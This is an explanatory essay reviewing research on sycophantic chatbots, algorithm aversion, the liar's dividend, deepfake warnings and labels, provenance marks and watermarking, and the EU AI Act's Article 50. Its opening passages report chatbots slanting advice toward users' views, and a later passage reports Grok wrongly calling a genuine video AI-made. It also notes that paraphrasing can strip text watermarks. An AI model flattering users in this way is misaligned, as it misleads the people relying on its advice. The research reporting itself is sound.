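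The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. On questions with a correct answer, they also became slightly more accurate. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

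This is probably because even a slanted reply contains some facts and objections the user had not considered, and because people allow for the slant. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less but did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less often, perhaps because they had learned to discount its agreement.

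These results conflict less with the experiments on quarrels than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their experiments don't show whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than no advice. Also, few people feel as strongly about an imaginary investment as about a fight with a sister. And a single short chat about each decision leaves little time for a feedback loop to develop.

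The two studies also differ on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a level that current models have already reached, which would give companies little reason to change it. When the researchers sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found that their own chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

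Other measurements vary widely because they test different things. In a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues, models gave way to a user's objections on 58% of medical and mathematical questions. Chandra and colleagues use this study to estimate how sycophantic real chatbots are, but in most of those cases the model corrected a wrong answer. It gave up a right answer on only 15% of all questions. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which researchers repeatedly gave seven models the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

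A low score on that test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it gives advice. A model can check a claim about squares against what it has learned, but when a user describes a quarrel, the model has only the user's account.

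## Distrust: rejecting good advice and genuine evidence

Trusting too little can do as much harm as trusting too much. A doctor who dismisses an AI's correct diagnosis fails her patient as much as one who accepts a wrong one. If voters believe a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe is a deepfake, they may re-elect him.

### Giving up on a machine that makes mistakes

Simple statistical formulas predict many things better than people do, from students' grades to parole violations. In 136 studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed in 2000, formulas beat human forecasters by about 10% on average. People often refuse to use the formulas anyway, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced part of this reluctance to people seeing a formula make mistakes.

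In the first of their five experiments, 361 people used application details to predict MBA students' percentile rank in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions. Some participants first saw how well the model had done on 15 students, some saw how well they had done themselves, and others saw both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students or on their own.

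People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model averaged 3.0 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's results. People's confidence in themselves did not clearly fall after they saw their own mistakes.

Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. The model's predictions were off by about 23 percentiles on average. If the students' true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who guessed 50 every time would have been off by an average of 25. People who saw the model's predictions were right to conclude that it was not very good, but they were wrong to prefer their own predictions, which were off by about 27.

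That excuse does not apply to a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's errors there were half as large as people's, yet people who had seen its results were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. Among those who had seen the model outperform a person, though, the effect was clear only in the larger of the two experiments that used this task.

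In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) confirmed this with 280 participants, but found that showing people how the model worked made no clear difference.

### Preferring the machine's advice

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

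weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), participants gave an average weight of 0.45 to the algorithm's advice and 0.30 to other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Participants also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting the popularity of songs and whom a stranger would find attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict one of these results, the researchers expected participants to favor people's advice over an algorithm's.

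These findings conflict less with Dietvorst and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, participants who had seen no results also tended to choose the model. People also discount almost any advice in favour of their own opinion, so they are more likely to prefer an algorithm to a stranger's judgement than to their own. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

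People's preference for AI or human judgment also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to call for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. According to MIT Sloan, people prefer AI for forecasting sales. In medicine, people often want personal treatment. A 2019 study by Longoni and colleagues, described in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), found that people resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unique about them. One weakness of the meta-analysis is that coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed at each task.

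Aversion may be fading as people get used to AI. In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled two decades of consumer experiments and found a modest average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. But aversion has not disappeared. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis on generative AI, which found that people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it.

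Expertise and a prior opinion seem to matter with LLMs as well. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers, who could ask a chatbot straight away, rarely rejected correct advice. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had to answer first, and they often rejected correct advice that contradicted them. Similarly, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that drivers for a large Asian ride-sharing company were less likely to go where an AI sent them if its suggestion conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. However, the AI was designed to make the whole system efficient, so drivers who ignored it may have been sensibly protecting their own income.

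### The liar's dividend

People can also reject genuine evidence. In 2019 the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once the public knows deepfake software can fabricate a video, someone caught on a real one can call it fake and hope that enough people believe him. They called this benefit the liar's dividend, and expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes.

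Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant read or watched a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents. Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, compared text with video. The table shows how much each reply raised support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

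| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read either reply. Opposition fell somewhat even among supporters of the opposing party.

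The lie therefore worked best where deepfakes were not involved. This may be partly because politicians in the video experiments had to allege that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text experiments only had to deny a story. The one success against video came in late 2022, when more people had heard of deepfakes, but also just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong.

It is also unclear how much of the dividend is new. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation won the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising did. The effect of an ordinary denial fell in between, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish it from either. The dividend may therefore be the same benefit that liars have always gained from denying things.

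Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find that a politician could benefit from calling a genuine video fake. In early 2024 they showed 182 German-speaking participants, mostly students, a real clip of an American state politician slurring their words, supposedly while drunk. Participants then read that the politician had either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.0 after the apology, and were more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated.

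This does not overturn the earlier result. Nobody in the German experiment saw a politician who stayed silent, and an apology confirms the accusation, so the apology itself may have lowered the ratings. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the politician's advantage (0.20 of 1.22 points) to people believing that the clip was manipulated. The participants also knew little about these politicians, whereas viewers in the American experiments were somewhat familiar with half of the videos.

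### Genuine recordings that people called fake

The family of a driver who had died in a crash sued Tesla and wanted to use recorded remarks that Elon Musk had made about self-driving at a 2016 conference. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers argued in court that the remarks might be deepfakes, because Musk is famous and therefore a frequent target (Βλαχάκης, 2026, *«Είναι AI»*). The video had been on YouTube for years. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

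In 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that he was dead, but many viewers called it AI-made. At an earlier press conference, a trick of the light had seemed to give him a sixth finger, a common flaw in old AI images, so in the café he held up both hands to let viewers count his fingers. Doubters compared his ears with older photographs and asked why his cup stayed full after he drank. Detection programs disagreed, and one rated the genuine video "96.9% AI". Like the "93% match" in Robert Dillon's case, that number was only a program's score, but doubters could cite it as if it were proof.

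In Netanyahu's case, the doubt came from the audience, and nobody guilty benefited from it. Such doubt can have serious consequences even when no liar starts it. In Gabon, suspicion that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup in 2019. Later analysis found no evidence that the video had been manipulated.

Officials can also spread doubt without lying about any particular recording. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images but did not identify the images. Fake images may well have circulated, but without knowing which they were, people could apply his warning to any footage they disliked.

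### When doubt is reasonable

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he did, there is a 50% chance that a video of it would surface. If he did not, there is a 1% chance that someone would release a fake. When a video appears, Bayes' rule puts the chance that he took the bribe at

(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 93%.

Now suppose that fakes are so common that one would surface 25% of the time even if nothing had happened. The same video then raises the chance to only

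(0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 33%.

The viewer reasons correctly both times. A propagandist can therefore protect the politician just by convincing people that fakes are everywhere, without discrediting this video. He gains most if fakes are actually rare.

When fakes are common, videos also no longer settle arguments. The next table repeats the calculation for a supporter of the politician, an opponent and a neutral viewer, who start with different opinions.

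| Belief before the video | After it, if fakes are rare (1%) | After it, if fakes are common (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter: 5% | 72% | 10% |
| Neutral viewer: 20% | 93% | 33% |
| Opponent: 60% | 99% | 75% |

When fakes are rare, all three end up thinking he probably took the bribe, but when fakes are common, the supporter and the opponent still disagree. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports a similar result from experiments in 2020, in which people often mistook authentic videos of a scandal for deepfakes if the politician belonged to their own party. The researchers blame partisan bias, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Bias probably plays a part, but people who sincerely thought better of their own side would also be more likely to doubt videos of its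 scandals.

Viewers should give the politician's denial much less weight than the number of fakes. An innocent politician would always call the video fake. If a guilty one would do so 60% of the time, the denial multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6, which lowers the neutral viewer's belief from 93% to 88%. If every guilty politician used the excuse, the denial shouldn't change the viewer's belief.

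### Warnings that make people doubt everything

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that, during the 2026 midterm campaign, experts worried that AI-made advertisements would lead voters to doubt real material as well. General warnings about deepfakes can have the same effect. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found in two online experiments that telling people about deepfakes did not help them spot one, but made them more likely to think any political video was fake, even if it was real.

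A warning that makes people reject fake and real videos at the same rate is likely to do more harm than good when most videos are real. Suppose that five of every 100 videos someone sees are fake, and that a warning makes her reject an extra 10% of both kinds. On average, she rejects 0.5 more fake videos and 9.5 more real ones, or 19 real videos for every fake. The warning is worthwhile only if believing a fake video does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a real one, which seems unlikely for ordinary news.

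In 2023 Van der Meer and colleagues found that warning people about misinformation could also make accurate written news less credible to them. A single politician's false claim that a story is misinformation seems to do less general damage. Schiff and colleagues did not find that such claims lowered trust in the media compared with silence, and Grohmann and colleagues did not find that they lowered it compared with an apology. In one American experiment, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press was right.

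Practical training seems safer than a warning alone. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans, including showing them typical flaws in fake images and letting them practise with feedback. The training improved their ability to tell fake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real images. The typical flaws will change as generators improve, so people would need to keep learning new ones.

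Looking for flaws can also lead people to doubt genuine recordings of poor quality. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that visually distorting a real video made its message much less credible to viewers, although they learned just as much from it. The experiment used only one video per condition. If the result holds more widely, a shaky phone recording of a real crime may convince people less than a polished fake.

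### Trusting the chatbot and doubting the camera

Some people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers and others doubted genuine recordings, but none of the experiments described here measured both tendencies in the same people. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers leaned strongly towards accepting what the chatbot told them, while the 2026 players of Müller's voice game leaned slightly towards calling recordings fake. The tasks were different, and the players were told to expect fakes, while the puzzle-solvers weren't warned about the chatbot.

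Still, there are reasons to expect the two errors to occur together. Most public warnings about AI have concerned fake videos and voices, so people may be suspicious of a recording but not of a chatbot's tidy paragraph. Someone also usually disputes a recording of a scandal, whereas a chatbot's answer often goes unchallenged. Confirmation bias could produce both errors too, since a chatbot tends to agree with its user, while an embarrassing video of a favourite politician conflicts with what supporters want to believe.

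Some people who doubted Netanyahu's café video asked Grok about it. The chatbot told them the video was AI-made, according to an incident database at MIT that Βλαχάκης cites. Anyone who accepted this answer put too much trust in a chatbot and wrongly dismissed a genuine recording.

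## Labels, warnings and corrections

People who doubt genuine videos and believe chatbots' mistakes seem to need better information about where content comes from. Labels on AI-made content could inform people of its origin, make them doubt its accuracy, or stop it from influencing what they believe and do. Experiments show that informing people of the origin often doesn't produce the other two effects, although laws that require labels often assume that it does.

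### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans a short argument written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

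Without a label, 39% of people thought a person had written the argument, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Across the two labelled groups, 92% believed the label. The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But the labels made no significant difference to this shift, to how accurate people thought the argument was, or to their willingness to share it.

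A small effect remains possible. The argument labelled as AI-written moved opinion by 0.11 points more than the unlabelled one, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. The label also had little to tell the 31% who would have guessed that the author was an AI. It raised the share who believed this to 94.6%, an increase of about 64 percentage points. If it works only by changing that belief, the largest loss of persuasion consistent with the interval is

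1.73 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 2.7 points

for each person it informed, or a little over a quarter of the total shift. Older participants were an exception to the general pattern, since the AI label persuaded them about 3 points less than the human label did. The word "expert" may also have lent the AI some authority that an ordinary label would not.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about universal basic income to 3,861 British adults recruited from a random sample of addresses. For about half of them, the article ended with a sentence naming ChatGPT as its author. This lowered ratings of the article's accuracy slightly, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and made people less interested in the policy, but did not clearly change their support for it. Everyone read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the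 article itself persuaded anyone.

The label lowered accuracy ratings less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. In mid-2024, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the same label might cause less doubt now.

Doubt also does harm when the content is good. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Those who knew from the start that AI had helped to produce the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Those who found out only afterwards lost trust in the organisation that had sent the message. An honest health agency is therefore harmed by disclosing its use of AI, though less than if readers discover it later.

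### What the label says

Some labels describe how content was made, and others warn that it may mislead. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, using AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, with 3,223 Americans, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. A fall of 0.14 standard deviations is small. It would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile.

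In the second experiment, with 4,356 people, a label reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations when it both identified the image as AI-generated and warned that it could mislead. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post.

All of these images were misleading, so any doubt was justified. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. In signal detection theory, such a label changes people's criterion (how readily they judge something false) without improving their sensitivity (how well they tell true from false).

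In a Chinese experiment, 433 participants rated the credibility of eight health posts written by ChatGPT, half of which repeated debunked rumours. A red notice that the text was AI-generated lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts by about 0.7. Participants rated true posts about 0.8 points above false ones without the notice, but rated the two about equally with it. The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims that look factual more believable.

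That finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study used only four false posts, and the researchers had chosen ones that pilot readers found fairly implausible, so their ratings had more room to rise than to fall. Most other studies have found that AI labels lower credibility or leave it unchanged.

Labeling a text as human-written can matter more than disclosing the use of AI. In *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating a tradition as proof. People had written all the comments with help from AI, but the researchers varied what they told participants about the author.

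| Label | Logic rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, while the human label made people much more lenient towards bad reasoning. The two groups that gave lenient ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully. A propagandist might gain more by falsely claiming to be human than he would lose by admitting to using AI. But Gallegos and colleagues found no clear advantage for the human label, so the effect may depend on the task.

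### Knowing that a video is fake

Readers who ignore an AI label on an argument may be acting sensibly, because a good argument for paying athletes is no worse if software wrote it. It makes less sense to ignore a label on a faked confession, because the confession provides no evidence of guilt.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether people disregard a deepfake video once they know it is fake. In two experiments, participants saw a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admitting he had taken a bribe. In a third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table shows how many judged the person guilty because of the video's content.

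| What participants saw | Official (second experiment) | Influencer (third experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake video, no warning | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake video, general warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | Not tested |
| Fake video, warning that this one was fake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Genuine video, no warning | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Genuine video, wrongly flagged as fake | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| Confession hidden by background noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

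For the official, the specific warning removed

(86.5 − 47.1) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 52%

of the fake video's effect. The groups had only 34 to 60 people each, so this figure is rough.

Some participants did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the video's remaining influence. Among those who accepted that the video was a deepfake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments still relied on it to conclude the person was guilty.

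A viewer only has to accept a warning to know that a video is fake, but to discount the video, she also has to remember the warning when she judges the official, work out which of her impressions came from the video, and set them aside. People can't easily tell how much a video has affected them, so they don't know how much to adjust their judgment. Over time, they may also stop connecting the warning with the video, as Hovland and Weiss's students did with articles and their sources. Clark and Lewandowsky asked their questions straight after the video, so their experiments can't show whether the warning's effect lasts.

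Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the official is guilty if the video is fake and a 95% chance if it is genuine. If she is 80% sure it is fake, her belief in his guilt should be

0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 95% = 27%.

She would think him more likely guilty than not only if she were less than about 53% sure that the video was fake. Some participants who accepted the warning appear to have answered only "maybe yes" when asked if the video was a deepfake, and a few of them may have been that unsure.

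The setting was also artificial, because the official was invented and participants had little to judge him by except the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as a film's audience can think a character guilty while knowing that the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of explanation.

The general warning reduced judgements of guilt without making people more likely to think the video was fake. It also reduced these judgements when the video was genuine, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. Wrongly flagging the genuine video of the official helped him even more, which is another way a guilty person can benefit from the liar's dividend.

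### Attacking the witness and filling the gap

A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning would work better if people also had reason to distrust the speaker. In two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants, people read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then saw a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions.

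The warning and the attack on the witness's character each reduced belief in the politician's guilt. But even together they removed only about half of the effect the video had on an unwarned audience that heard she was a doctor. The warning also made less difference when the voiceover had already discredited her. This overlap makes sense, because the witness's honesty and convictions are irrelevant if the video is fake. Attacking her would then also be unfair to a real person whose face someone had stolen.

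In the first experiment, the researchers gave the witness a synthetic voice with either a British or an Indian accent. They expected prejudice to make the Indian-accented version less credible, but listeners believed it more. Listeners may have found flaws in the synthetic voice easier to hear in a familiar accent.

When false information still influences people after it has been corrected, psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people build a story of what happened, and a correction removes part of the story without replacing it. If they learn that the politician was not driving but not who was, they may go back to the discredited answer because they have no other. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read about a warehouse fire that careless storage of flammable materials seemed to have caused. Telling them later that the materials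 had never been there did little to stop them from blaming the materials, but offering arson as another cause helped considerably.

A useful correction explains what happened as well as what didn't. The tailored rebuttals that reversed AI-induced belief in conspiracy theories were long enough to do this, but a one-line label is not. Warnings may also prepare people for a correction. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment with a misleading AI-written article. A warning that AI makes mistakes had no effect by itself, but it made a later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the article's influence.

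### Inoculation against manipulation

Researchers can teach people about manipulation before they encounter a false claim. William McGuire developed this idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People see a weakened version of a misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it, which should make stronger versions easier to resist. Modern programmes usually teach people to recognise techniques such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, so that one lesson can apply to many subjects.

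In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested short videos of this kind, including as advertisements on YouTube. Within about a day, YouTube viewers were roughly 5% better at recognising a manipulation technique than people who had not seen the videos. The gain was small, but these viewers had not volunteered for a study, and advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

People taught to recognise manipulation could still simply become more suspicious of everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used signal detection theory to reanalyse experiments on inoculation games. They found that the games mainly made players more likely to call any news false, without improving their ability to tell true from false. In 2025 a larger analysis of 33 inoculation experiments, by Almog Simchon and colleagues, found that participants got better at telling the two apart and did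 not become more suspicious in general. It also covered types of inoculation other than games, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The benefits fade unless people refresh them. In five experiments with 11,759 participants, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade sooner. Reminders helped, mainly by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

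These programmes may also be teaching people to resist the wrong techniques. The YouTube videos covered emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the most persuasive chatbots were polite and made many factual claims. GPT-4o could also mislead people using only true statements. Someone trained to notice angry language may find such a chatbot reassuring. A lesson in resisting this kind of persuasion would have to teach people to ask what a list of facts leaves out, which is harder to show in a short video.

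### Training people to spot fakes

Short training can help people tell fake images from real ones. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues tested this on synthetic faces. People with ordinary face-recognition skills identified 31% of the fakes without training and 51% after about five minutes of learning to look for flaws such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth. Super-recognisers identified 41% without training and 64% with it.

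After training, ordinary viewers still missed about half the fakes, even though they were looking for them and took the test straight after the lesson. Training may therefore be more useful to a journalist or investigator who examines suspicious images every day than to the general public.

### What a missing label implies

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. If some false stories have warnings, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false ones without warnings.

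If a share f of false headlines has warnings, the overall effect is beneficial only when

16.1f + 36.2(1 − f) < 29.8,

which means when f is above about 32%. The calculation assumes that the effect on unmarked headlines stays the same however many have warnings. In reality, readers would probably draw weaker conclusions from a missing warning if warnings were rare. The problem disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified, since a missing mark then no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check.

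People may draw a similar inference from labels for AI content, and those with most reason to mislead are the least likely to use them. Suppose that of 100 images, 70 are genuine, 28 are harmless AI images and two are AI-made fakes meant to deceive. Without labels, a viewer who knows these proportions thinks any given image has a 30% chance of being AI-made. If everyone except the deceivers adds a label, only two of the 72 unlabelled images are AI-made, or about 3%. Her increased trust is justified for the 70 genuine images, but it also makes the two fakes more convincing.

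Researchers have not established that AI labels have this effect in practice. In most of the experiments above, each person saw a single item or the same label throughout. The Chinese participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts together, but there was no comparison group that saw no labels, so we can't tell whether the unlabelled posts gained credibility. Spearing and colleagues also cite studies in which warnings about AI content lowered trust in both true and false information.

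### Marks that software can check

A more technical approach is to attach proof of origin to the content itself. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies called C2PA. A camera or editing program calculates a hash, a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint. It then signs the hash with a secret key and attaches the signature, along with a record of how the file was made and edited. Anyone can recalculate the hash and use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone has altered the file without recording the change, the new hash won't match the signed one.

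A camera's signed record can help with distrust, because a news agency can use it to show that a recording came from its camera. It does not show that the scene was real, since someone could stage an event or photograph a screen. The record can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken.

More often the record gets lost. A screenshot doesn't carry it, and many platforms remove it from uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it did so in a description that viewers had to open.

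Watermarks are harder to remove because they are part of the content. In one method for text, published by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret rule divides the possible next words into "green" and "red" lists at each step, and the model slightly favours green ones. (The lists actually contain tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A reader notices nothing, but software that knows the rule can count the green words. If half of all words are green by chance, a text of T words with g green ones has a score of

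z = (g − 0.5T) ÷ √(0.25T).

A 200-word text with 140 green words scores 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach by chance. If someone rewrites it and only 110 green words remain, the score falls to 1.4, which about one in 12 unmarked texts would reach. Paraphrasing can therefore hide the mark, and someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave it out.

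Even when the marks survive, people have to interpret them. In 2023 K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues showed provenance information to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The information often helped them recognise deceptive media, but when it was incomplete or invalid, some disbelieved honest content.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has now made many of these measures compulsory. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), it should help people recognise AI and so reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". Its main duties are:

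| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Companies that provide generative AI | Put machine-readable marks on its output |
| Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| Organisations and professionals who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

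Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, as the law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*.

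The evidence supports Article 50 as a way of informing people, which is a reasonable aim in itself. Most of Gallegos and colleagues' participants could not identify the author of an unlabelled argument, but almost all could when it was accurately labelled. The evidence that labelling reduces manipulation is much weaker. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots were just as persuasive when they identified themselves as AI. A warning removed only about half the effect of a fake confession.

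The law requires the milder kind of label, which discloses that content is artificial but not whether it is misleading. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels with a warning tended to reduce belief more. But someone has to decide which content deserves a warning, and many people would not want a government or platform to do so. A label about origin avoids that judgement, though it also casts some doubt on accurate content.

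The exception for edited text is broad. The Iranian operation described earlier used ChatGPT to polish articles and persuaded real publications to accept them. If an editor had reviewed such an article and taken responsibility for it, the publication would probably not have had to label it, and readers would still not have known who was behind it. The exception still makes sense, because newspapers use AI for many ordinary tasks and are already responsible for what they print.

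Visible labels also depend on the person who publishes the content. Someone who clones a manager's voice to steal money is already breaking the law and is unlikely to add a disclosure, so companies still need to call back on a known number. The duty to add machine-readable marks could cover more cases because it falls on the company that makes the generator, and the marks may remain in a propagandist's video even if he doesn't want them. Article 50(2) requires these marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", though it allows for cost and technical limits, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU AI Act* (2026).

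The audience can't see such a mark, and the Commission's guidelines don't accept it as a substitute for a visible label, according to the law firm William Fry in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. When the publisher hides the origin, viewers learn of it only if a platform or other service reads the mark and tells them. Article 50 does not itself require platforms to do that for content their users post.
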